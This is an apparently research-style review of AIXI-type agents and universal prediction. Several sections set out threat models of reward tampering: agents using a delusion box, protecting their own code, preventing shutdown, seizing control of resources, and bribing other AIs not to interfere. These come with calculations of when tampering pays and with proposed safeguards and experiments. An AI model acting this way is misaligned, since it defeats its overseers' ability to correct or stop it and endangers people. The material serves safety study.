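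If the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code, the reward-maximiser has a reason to protect that code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that makes the box report 0 for ever. The best reward-maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. It can fake its reward and still watch the world for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations too, so they can't see those threats.

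None of this required looking inside an environment program. Even the knowledge-seeking agent's goal depends only on the combined weight of the programs that still fit its history. But Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as they need.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne try to explain why an agent would seek out something like a delusion box. Cohen sets out the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right, so the designers have no trouble measuring what they want. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the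 result as its reward.

Two hypotheses fit all the agent's past rewards. Under the world hypothesis, which Cohen calls "distal", the reward equals the number on the box. Under the signal hypothesis, which he calls "proximal", it equals the number the camera captures. The agent can find out which is right by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It will receive a reward of 1, because the reward passes through the camera.

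From then on, the best plan is to always keep a 1 in front of the camera. People would take the paper away or switch the agent off, so Cohen expects an agent with a long horizon to make sure they never can. Even then, it could always protect its reward a little more, for instance by building a defence against comets. It would keep using energy for this, and people need energy to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

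As Cohen explains it, the argument makes six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias against the signal hypothesis.
4. Experiments cost little compared with what the agent could gain.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, some of them would probably let it take over the world.
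6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the first two assumptions almost by definition, since ξ includes every computable environment and the expectimax tree already counts the benefit of information. Whether AIXI runs the test therefore depends on its initial bias and how much reward it would lose by experimenting. The disaster depends on the last two assumptions. Without them, the agent receives a high reward until somebody removes the paper.

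### When the test is worth running

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal hypothesis has a probability of 1/3 and the agent's ordinary work gives it a reward of 0.5 per step. Its discount factor is 0.9, so the next step has a weight of 0.1 and all later steps together have a weight of 0.9. The agent can stop working for one step to test the hypothesis by holding up the paper. Its reward for that step is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it isn't. After a successful test, the agent can get 1 at every later step, and after a failed one it goes back to work.

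Not testing is worth 0.5. Testing is worth

0.1 · (1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 0) + 0.9 · (1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 0.5) ≈ 0.03 + 0.60 = 0.63.

The agent tests the box, although it thinks the test will probably fail. Ring and Orseau's bound requires a 2/3 probability of success at the same ordinary reward, because it leaves out what the agent can gain by trying the box once and giving up if nothing happens.

The agent loses 0.5 for one step if the test fails and gains 0.5 at every step if it succeeds. Testing is therefore better whenever the odds on the signal hypothesis are above 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If each hypothesis has only one program, every extra bit in the signal program halves those odds. The table gives the largest number of extra bits at which the agent would still test.

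| Discount factor | Lowest probability at which testing pays | Extra bits the signal program can have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1/11 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 1/101 | 6.6 |
| 0.999999 | about one in a million | 19.9 |

An agent biased against the signal hypothesis needs much more patience before testing it is worthwhile. Cohen's example of an agent that wouldn't test is a chess program. The hypothesis that it gets a reward for winning is very short, while the alternative has to describe a planet with a computer on it that scores the game. If that took only 100 extra bits, the agent would have to care about roughly 10^30 future moves before a test was worth giving up one move's reward.

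An agent that already gets high reward from ordinary work also has less reason to test. If ordinary work gave a reward of 0.9 per step, testing would be worth only about 0.87.

The example assumes that the agent can keep its reward of 1 forever. If an agent that acts on a true result keeps control with probability q and otherwise gets nothing more, testing is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.56. If people also switch the agent off after a failed test, testing is worth at most 1/3, and the agent should keep working. Cohen accepts this for agents too weak to take over. He doubts that the argument applies to them, because they would lose too much by doing anything that looks bad.

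### Where the one-third comes from

Someone who had only the numbers in ξ could do this whole calculation without knowing that one hypothesis is about a display and the other about a camera. They would need the probability of each reward after the agent holds up the paper, and the values of the plans that follow. For AIXI, the two hypotheses are just environment programs that match the history so far but give different predictions about what follows one action.

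The 1/3 is harder to obtain. Both hypotheses predict the past rewards equally well, so the answer depends on the lengths of their programs. Cohen defends assumption 3 by arguing that an agent doing useful work in the world already has to model cameras and computers in detail, so the signal hypothesis needs little extra code. This is plausible, but nobody has written the two programs and compared their lengths. The choice of reference machine also matters, since a 500-bit compiler could easily overturn a 3.3-bit margin.

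Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, are more confident about AIXI. Its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer, and they expect this hypothesis to dominate AIXI's beliefs eventually because it is true. AIXI's convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that, since a dogmatic prior could stop AIXI from ever touching the keyboard. But ordinary accidents might give the agent enough evidence for the signal hypothesis without tampering, such as the supervisor's finger slipping or a smudge on the lens turning a 3 into an 8.

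### Objections to the assumptions

One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that designers could teach the agent to ignore the paper by occasionally covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as wrong. Cohen replied that this refutes only the simplest signal hypothesis. A slightly longer one, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button, still fits. Many such tricks might make the signal hypothesis so long that the agent never considers it, and he would like people to study this. By the calculation above, the tricks would need to add about seven bits for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, if the two programs started out equally long.

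The interviewers also asked why the agent wouldn't simply change the number in its own memory, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that after doing so, it would still have to stop people from switching off the computer. This agrees with Ring and Orseau's result, in which the agent has maximum reward and only has to survive.

Cohen thinks other AI systems could not restrain such an agent if they too would take control of their rewards given the chance. A more capable agent could offer them the maximum reward for ever in return for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. So at least one of the systems restraining the agent must not be a far-sighted reward-maximiser, a requirement that is restrictive but not impossible to meet.

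The commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement who compared alignment to an assistance game rejects the starting point. In the commenter's view, agents like AIXI unsurprisingly end up tampering with their reward, because they solve a problem in which reward never had to convey what anyone wanted. The 2022 paper discusses assistance games, but the commenter thinks it pairs an ideally powerful learner with a very crude way for the human to communicate. People know their observations come through eyes and ears, yet they still learn what other people want. The commenter sees no reason to rank hypotheses about human wishes as AIXI would, since AIXI doesn't solve assistance games.

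Much of this disagreement is about assumption 3. If people can learn each other's wishes even though their senses can be fooled, it may be because they start with a strong bias towards hypotheses about what others mean. Cohen agrees that an agent with a strong enough bias of this kind would not tamper, but he doubts that designers will get such a bias by default in an agent that has to work out new tasks as it goes. Whether training produces agents that maximise reward at all is a separate dispute.

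### Agents that would not run the test

The same beliefs can lead to different behaviour under a different decision rule. Cohen has studied a pessimistic agent that considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model in which that plan does worst. In the example, testing is worth 1 under the signal hypothesis and 0.45 under the world hypothesis, while not testing is worth 0.5 under both. The pessimistic agent therefore compares 0.45 with 0.5 and leaves the camera alone.

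Cohen and colleagues designed another exception, called BoMAI. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and plans to maximise only the rewards in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. It has received all those rewards before anything it has said can affect the outside world, so it would gain nothing from a plan that continued outside. It could still manipulate the operator into giving high rewards. BoMAI also plans using only the most probable model of the world, so in the example it would act on the world hypothesis and have no reason to run the test. When it needs to explore, a human mentor chooses the actions.

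The sealed room makes outside influence useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this. Cohen and colleagues show that it eventually does, using a prior that restricts how much information an environment program can store, along with an assumption that they check by experiment. Under this prior, a program's weight depends on its use of memory as well as its length. As with Xu's penalty on running time, the inner workings of programs affect the agent by changing the distribution.

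A third approach is to have the agent value something other than reward. Wyeth and Hutter cite the 2022 argument as a reason to extend AIXI to other utility functions. That may not be enough, because a utility function that depends only on observations has the same weakness. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal but still uses the delusion box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that the agent assign utility to the state of the world in its own model. The agent would then gain nothing by faking an observation, because its model would include the fake. This requires an accurate model, but the paper points out that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters anyway, such as someone shooting themselves with a pistol they mistook for a hair dryer.

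The splitting argument fails for an agent like this. How the weight of Left was divided between the single instruction and the simulated village with its shopkeeper made no difference to AIXI, but it matters to an agent that values the shopkeeper's welfare. Moving weight from one program to the other leaves that agent's predictions about percepts unchanged but may change the values of its plans. We could still describe the agent by probabilities and values, but the probabilities would have to cover what happens inside the environment programs.

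### Evidence that would help

Answering the question for AIXI would require a proof about how long the two kinds of program are on a reference machine that people have some reason to accept. An experiment could measure the bias in agents that people can build. Researchers could give an agent a signal that has always matched the intended target, offer it a low-effort way to separate the two, and vary how far ahead it plans. If it begins to test at longer horizons, the horizon at which it starts gives an estimate of the odds it assigns to the signal hypothesis. If it never tests, it may have a strong bias towards the intended target, or it may not be weighing the two hypotheses at all.

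The agent must have no reason to expect a penalty for testing. Otherwise, we would learn little from good behaviour, because on Cohen's account a far-sighted agent that can't yet take over should leave the camera alone. AIXI Labs plans to test hypotheses from its theory on agents built from language models. The commenter would be interested to see a series of agents, each better than the last at helping people whose wishes it has to infer, until one suddenly ignores what they are trying to tell it. Even then, the commenter thinks the theory should study only agents that have to solve the assistance game.

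## Whether the description holds for agents with limited computation

Any agent that researchers could test has to finish its calculations before it acts. No program can compute AIXI's policy, so a real agent can at best approximate it. Its program might use shortcuts that change what the agent does, and then knowing its probability distribution and its rule for choosing plans would no longer be enough to predict its behaviour.

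### Searching for proofs

Hutter's computable version of AIXI is AIXItl, where t limits how long a program may run at each step and l limits its length in bits. Because a program can output any prediction of its own reward, however inaccurate, AIXItl first checks which programs within these limits make reliable predictions. It then runs those programs and takes the action chosen by the one that predicts the most reward.

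Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. Before it starts acting, AIXItl checks every proof up to a chosen length in a formal system of logic. It keeps a program only if it finds a proof that, after every history, the program's estimate is no higher than the value, under the universal distribution ξ, of continuing to follow that program. At each turn, AIXItl runs each remaining program for at most t steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

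Hutter claims that AIXItl is "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent within the same limits. The claim covers only agents whose reward estimates have a short enough proof, and it compares agents by those estimates. He means that after every history, AIXItl can guarantee at least as much reward as any of these agents can.

AIXItl's calculation at each step takes time of order t · 2^l. If l is 100 bits, about the length of twelve typed characters, there are roughly 10^30 programs. A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 40,000 years to run just one operation of each program. AIXItl must also search for proofs, but only once.

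The distribution ξ still sets the standard for the estimates, but it no longer determines what the agent does. AIXItl has to prove things about agent programs before it can use them, so its behaviour depends on how those programs are written. If a simple program and a convoluted one always give the same actions and the same estimates, AIXItl may still find a short proof for the simple one and none for the convoluted one. If every program for some excellent plan is too convoluted for a short proof, AIXItl will never follow that plan. A longer limit on proofs, or a stronger set of axioms, could let one of these programs through and change what AIXItl does, even if ξ, t and l stay the same. According to the splitting argument, AIXI has no such dependence on how an environment program works inside.

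### A short memory and a sampled future

In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) presented what they call the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. They built an agent they could run by leaving out most of the programs that AIXI considers. The agent, usually known as MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces ξ with context tree weighting and the full expectimax tree with random sampling.

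Context tree weighting predicts each bit from the bits just before it. A context tree specifies how far back to look, which can depend on what one finds there. After a 1, for example, a tree might ignore everything earlier, while after a 0 it might also check the previous bit. There are 458,330 such trees that look back at most five bits, and more than 200 billion that look back at most six. The method averages over all of them, with more weight on the smaller ones, and never has to list them. At each node of the largest tree, it calculates

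P(node) = ½ · P(stop here) + ½ · P(look back and find a 0) · P(look back and find a 1).

The "stop here" term treats all the bits that followed this context as tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. The other two terms apply the same calculation to the nodes one bit further back. If we multiply everything out, each tree appears exactly once. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path, so an agent that looks back 100 bits updates about 100 nodes.

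To choose an action, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture and averages their rewards, taking more samples for actions that have done well so far. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), the longer paper on the same agent, describes tests on small problems whose rules the agent didn't know, including mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. The hardest was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could sense only part of its surroundings. The agent learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. These results now matter mainly as history, because they showed that AIXI could lead to a working algorithm.

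We can still describe the predictions of an agent with limited computation by a distribution, but the distribution differs from AIXI's. For example, an agent that looks back only 100 bits will never learn to use a password that it saw 200 bits ago, however often the situation recurs, while AIXI would. We can work this out from the mixture without reading the agent's code.

The sampling causes more trouble. In the example with three programs, trying L first was worth 11/16 and trying R first was worth 10/16. Suppose an agent has the right probabilities and already knows how to continue after the first reward, but estimates these two values by sampling. With 50 sampled futures for each action, it will choose R a little less than one time in five. With 1,000 for each, it will do so about once in 50,000 decisions. Two agents with the same distribution and goal can therefore act differently because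 one draws more samples. Here we only need to add the number of samples to the description. In a larger problem, we would also need to know how the search decides which futures to sample.

### Networks trained on random programs

People wrote the methods described so far by hand, but a neural network can learn to approximate Solomonoff induction from examples. To see why, suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten, and half from a coin that lands heads one time in ten. The network is never told which coin produced a sequence, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual result. After a single head, the best possible forecast of another head is the Bayesian one, 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. A network that minimises the penalty must give this forecast, even though nobody programmed it to use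 Bayes' rule.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of random programs for a universal machine instead of on coin flips. If the programs run without limits, the best possible forecasts of their output are those of Solomonoff's universal distribution. In practice, the researchers had to limit each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. They prove that the resulting distribution approaches Solomonoff's as these limits grow.

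Random programs mostly print very dull sequences, so Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled programs in a way that made interesting ones 137 times as common. They prove that under mild conditions this still gives a universal distribution, much as the distribution stays universal when the random bits on the input tape don't come from a fair coin. The new distribution belongs to a different universal machine, so choosing the training data amounts to choosing the reference machine.

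"Learning Universal Predictors" describes training five kinds of neural network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 rounds of 128. Nobody can calculate the forecasts of Solomonoff induction, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on its total penalty. They calculated this limit from the prior probability of a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. All the networks did better than the limit, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. This doesn't mean that they beat Solomonoff induction, because the limit counts only one of the many programs that print each sequence. Transformers, one of the five kinds, also became slightly more accurate at tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, without any training on those tasks.

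A cleaner test used sequences from random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer matched it, and so did the largest LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the exact method works just as well, but the LSTM did somewhat worse and the Transformer failed badly.

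This result is strong evidence against describing a trained network by the distribution it learned to imitate. Both networks were trained on the same kind of data and made nearly the same forecasts up to 256 symbols, so nobody could have told from the distribution that they would differ later. The reason to expect a difference was in how they work. A Transformer needs a label for each position in the sequence, and this one was never trained with labels for positions beyond 256. We can still say each network has its own distribution over longer sequences, but nobody could have found it without running the network or examining how it was built.

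The evidence since then is mixed. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review experiments by their own group and others. On sequences from coins whose bias changes without warning, trained networks came very close to the exact Bayesian penalty, within about 0.01 nats over 256 tosses. Large language models also do surprisingly well on data other than text. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, could compress images to 48.0 per cent of their size, compared with 61.7 per cent for the PNG format. However, this figure leaves out the size of Chinchilla itself, which is far larger than the space saved.

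The same review reports a test that language models fail. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor that samples the next data point from its own forecast and updates on it should, on average, keep the same forecast. Language models' forecasts drift systematically instead. The review attributes this to the gap between an ideal network and one with limited size and training. That explanation is reasonable, but it means we can't assume Bayesian behaviour on a new problem without checking.

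Acting raises a difficulty that forecasting doesn't. Suppose a network learns to imitate an expert who can see which of two doors hides a prize. The network can't see the prize, so it picks a door at random. It then becomes confident that the prize is behind that door, because in its training data the expert's choice was always good evidence. The review describes Pedro Ortega's proposal to prevent such delusions by having the agent update only on the world's responses and never on its own actions. AIXI already does this, but joint AIXI doesn't.

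Good knowledge doesn't guarantee good actions. In a benchmark called LMAct, earlier language models could explain the best strategy for tic-tac-toe but then failed to follow it. Showing them more expert games often didn't help. Newer models may well do better, but a trained network's predictions guide its actions only if training created that connection, whereas AIXI's do so by definition.

### Two programs that compute the same function

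The splitting argument treats two programs with the same output as interchangeable. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) describes a setting in which Bayesian learning can favour one of them. In this setting, the universal machine has some probability of misreading each entry in a program. These probabilities can vary continuously, so every ordinary program becomes a point in a continuous space of unreliable ones. If a learner has a prior over this whole space, how strongly it favours a program depends on how well both the program and its unreliable neighbours fit the data.

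A small example of our own shows why. Suppose a program's answer depends on two entries, which the machine misreads with probabilities a and b. In one design, misreading either entry gives a wrong answer. In another, the second entry is a backup, so the answer is wrong only if the machine misreads both. With no misreadings, the two designs compute the same function. Of all possible pairs of a and b between 0 and 1, about 0.005 per cent keep the chance of a wrong answer below 1 per cent without the backup, compared with about 5.6 per cent with it. A learner that starts with a uniform prior and sees enough data to rule out error rates above 1 per cent will therefore give the design with the backup roughly a thousand times as much weight.

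Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures this effect by the learning coefficient, λ. The share of nearby settings with extra loss below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero. In the example, λ is 1 without the backup and 1/2 with it. After n data points, the weight of the neighbourhood around a program that fits perfectly is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), so among such programs, those with a smaller λ gradually gain weight relative to the others.

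Murfet and Troiani connect λ to how a program works by counting the misreadings that change its output. One of their examples is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The space around this program has 30 dimensions. When the machine runs for two steps on strings of one or two letters, only four of the 30 directions affect the fit to second order. Most single mistakes do no harm, and two further directions appear only because changes in different parts of the program compensate for each other. They also prove that if a program corrects its own errors as it runs, this limits how large its λ can be.

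They conclude that Bayesian learning is sensitive to the internal structure of programs, contrary to "a purely functional view of inference". That is right about the weights, but it may not refute the splitting argument, since moving weight between two programs that always give the same answers changes no forecast.

But in Murfet and Troiani's setting, the two programs only need to agree on the finite set of inputs that can occur in the data. If the program with the backup gives a different answer to some other input, the learner will make that program's forecast because of how the program is built. Someone who knew only that both programs fit the data could not have predicted this. So program structure can affect behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, although it does so by changing the distribution.

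Caution is needed because the value of λ depends on the universal machine, on how one models the misreadings and on how long the program runs. The comparison holds when there is a lot of data, and Murfet and Troiani expect that smaller terms may matter for programs. With little data, a wrong program with a small λ can beat a correct one. People also train neural networks by adjusting their parameters step by step, which differs from calculating a Bayesian posterior.

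### Connecting the two kinds of simplicity

Solomonoff measures simplicity in bits of code, while singular learning theory measures it by the share of settings that work. A 2025 post written at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, derives similar error bounds for both. Take any setting of a network's parameters that predicts well. A Bayesian learner that averages over all settings then satisfies

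total error ≤ total error of that setting + n · ε + log₂(1/V),

where n is the number of predictions and V is the share of all settings whose forecasts match that setting's to within ε on every input. In the example with two entries, with a tolerance of 1 per cent, the last term is about 4 bits with the backup and 14 bits without it. It plays the same role as program length does for Solomonoff.

The bound holds for any amount of data. Singular learning theory normally requires future inputs to resemble past ones, but this bound does not. However, the settings have to match on every input, including ones that may never occur, and this requirement can make V much smaller.

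The post then discusses whether a network's prior is equivalent to the prior of a universal machine with limited time and memory. One direction of the equivalence seems plausible, since such a machine can simulate a network if it has enough time and memory. The other direction is probably false for networks in general. For example, a family of polynomials fits the post's definition of a network but can't simulate a universal machine. The post's attempt to prove this direction for Transformers that write out their intermediate steps failed because parameters that should have been idle kept interfering with the calculation. Without such a proof, we can't assume that a trained network's prior is a universal distribution limited by time and memory. It might reflect the network's particular architecture instead.

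Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, find the learning coefficient inside Solomonoff's distribution. They start from a family of models with continuous parameters, such as coins with every possible bias. For each family that meets certain conditions, they construct a single machine that reads random bits, uses some of them to narrow down a parameter to smaller and smaller boxes, and prints data from the centre of the current box. The probability that it prints a given string is within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, of the probability that a Bayesian with that family would give it. Since M is at least a fixed multiple of what any one machine gives, it follows that

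−ln M(data) ≤ n · Lₙ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a term that stays bounded in probability.

Here n · Lₙ is the penalty for the best parameter in the family, and m is a whole number that depends on the same geometry as λ.

The formula is only an upper bound, and M can do much better. For coins with an unknown bias, λ is 1/2, so the second term is about 10 bits after a million tosses and keeps growing. But if the bias is exactly 2/3, a short program can specify that number, which adds a fixed number of bits however many tosses follow. The bound also concerns the probability of the data under the whole family, so it doesn't show that M gives more weight to one of two algorithms that compute the same thing. The result is therefore consistent with a description at the level of the distribution, and the 2025 paper remains the better evidence that structure matters.

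### Do capable agents become more like AIXI?

In July 2026, AIXI Labs said it believes that agents which plan far ahead and keep learning "converge towards some version of AIXI as they become increasingly powerful". If so, describing agents by their predictions and plans would become more accurate as they improved, and their internal workings would matter less. AIXI Labs says the claim still needs to be made rigorous, and it is unsure how closely agents would approach AIXI or how they would get there. Its open questions include how limited computation affects the preference for simple hypotheses.

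In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, Legg and Wyeth, give some reasons to take the idea seriously. Training a huge network to predict text from the internet looks like a limited form of universal prediction, and theoretical agents such as Self-AIXI and AIQI show that learned predictions can replace much of the planning. Adding software for search and decisions, or training the network further with rewards, would then turn it into an agent. They leave open how far today's methods achieve this and call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

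The commenter who compared alignment to an assistance game finds it plausible that theorists can define a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to think that the methods developers actually use will produce such a series. Developers now train a network on text and then give it rewards over short episodes, through a channel it can't easily tamper with. Short episodes make it easier to judge what deserves a reward, and the shared background of human text helps the network generalise as people expect. The commenter thinks developers will move to longer horizons only if they can still convey what they want, and that this need to communicate with the agent leads developers away from AIXI.

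AIXI Labs says it won't recommend training language models to be more like AIXI and, if anything, would recommend against it. This doesn't contradict its claim, which covers only agents that plan far ahead and keep learning. Developers choose whether to build such agents.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner raised a more basic doubt in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In many reinforcement-learning methods, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. Actions that came before a high reward become more likely, and so do the calculations that led to them. Turner considers a robot that gets a reward when it puts rubbish in a bin. As it does this, its network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with those. This process doesn't require the robot to represent reward or to want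 it.

This matters most for actions the agent has never tried. If the robot has a one in a million chance of tampering with its reward in any given episode, the chance that it ever does so in 10,000 episodes of training is about 1 per cent. If it never does, training can't directly reinforce tampering. AIXI can work out from its hypotheses what tampering would bring, without having tried it. A trained agent that models its own situation well and plans ahead could work this out too, if training has led it to care about reward. Turner's argument therefore shows only that reward training doesn't have to produce a reward-maximiser.

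Even if Turner is right, the general form of the description could survive, because a robot that cares about tidy rooms would still have predictions and plans. But the description would need a different account of what the plans are for, which we could not infer from the reward signal, and the robot would not converge to AIXI.

### Measurements that would decide it

Comparing what an agent predicts with what it does would be a better test of whether it is becoming more like AIXI than scores alone, since a tiny program with no beliefs can play the three-program game perfectly. Researchers could train agents of increasing size and planning horizon in environments simple enough to calculate the best plan exactly. They would get each agent's forecasts of what would follow every available action, work out which plan has the highest expected reward under those forecasts, and check whether the agent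 follows it. Using the agent's own forecasts separates bad planning from bad prediction. If agreement rises with capability, including in environments unlike those in training, that would support AIXI Labs. If the agents forecast well but don't choose accordingly, the description would be missing whatever produces their choices.

Researchers could test Turner's view by changing what earns a reward after training and no longer updating the network. An agent trained to collect coins might find records showing that leaving the coins alone now earns more reward. An agent that plans for reward should stop collecting coins as soon as it understands the records, while one that has come to value coins should continue. Researchers should let the agent discover the change for itself, because an agent that follows instructions would also stop if somebody told it to.

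Testing whether program structure matters requires networks that make the same forecasts on familiar data. Researchers could estimate each network's learning coefficient λ, or the share V in the Goodfire bound, and use it to predict the network's errors on longer or unfamiliar inputs. The post leaves open whether existing methods for estimating λ would work for V. If such estimates predict the errors better than the training distribution does, studying a network's internals would help to predict its behaviour. The failure at 1,024 symbols suggests that knowing the architecture will sometimes be enough to predict what a network will do.
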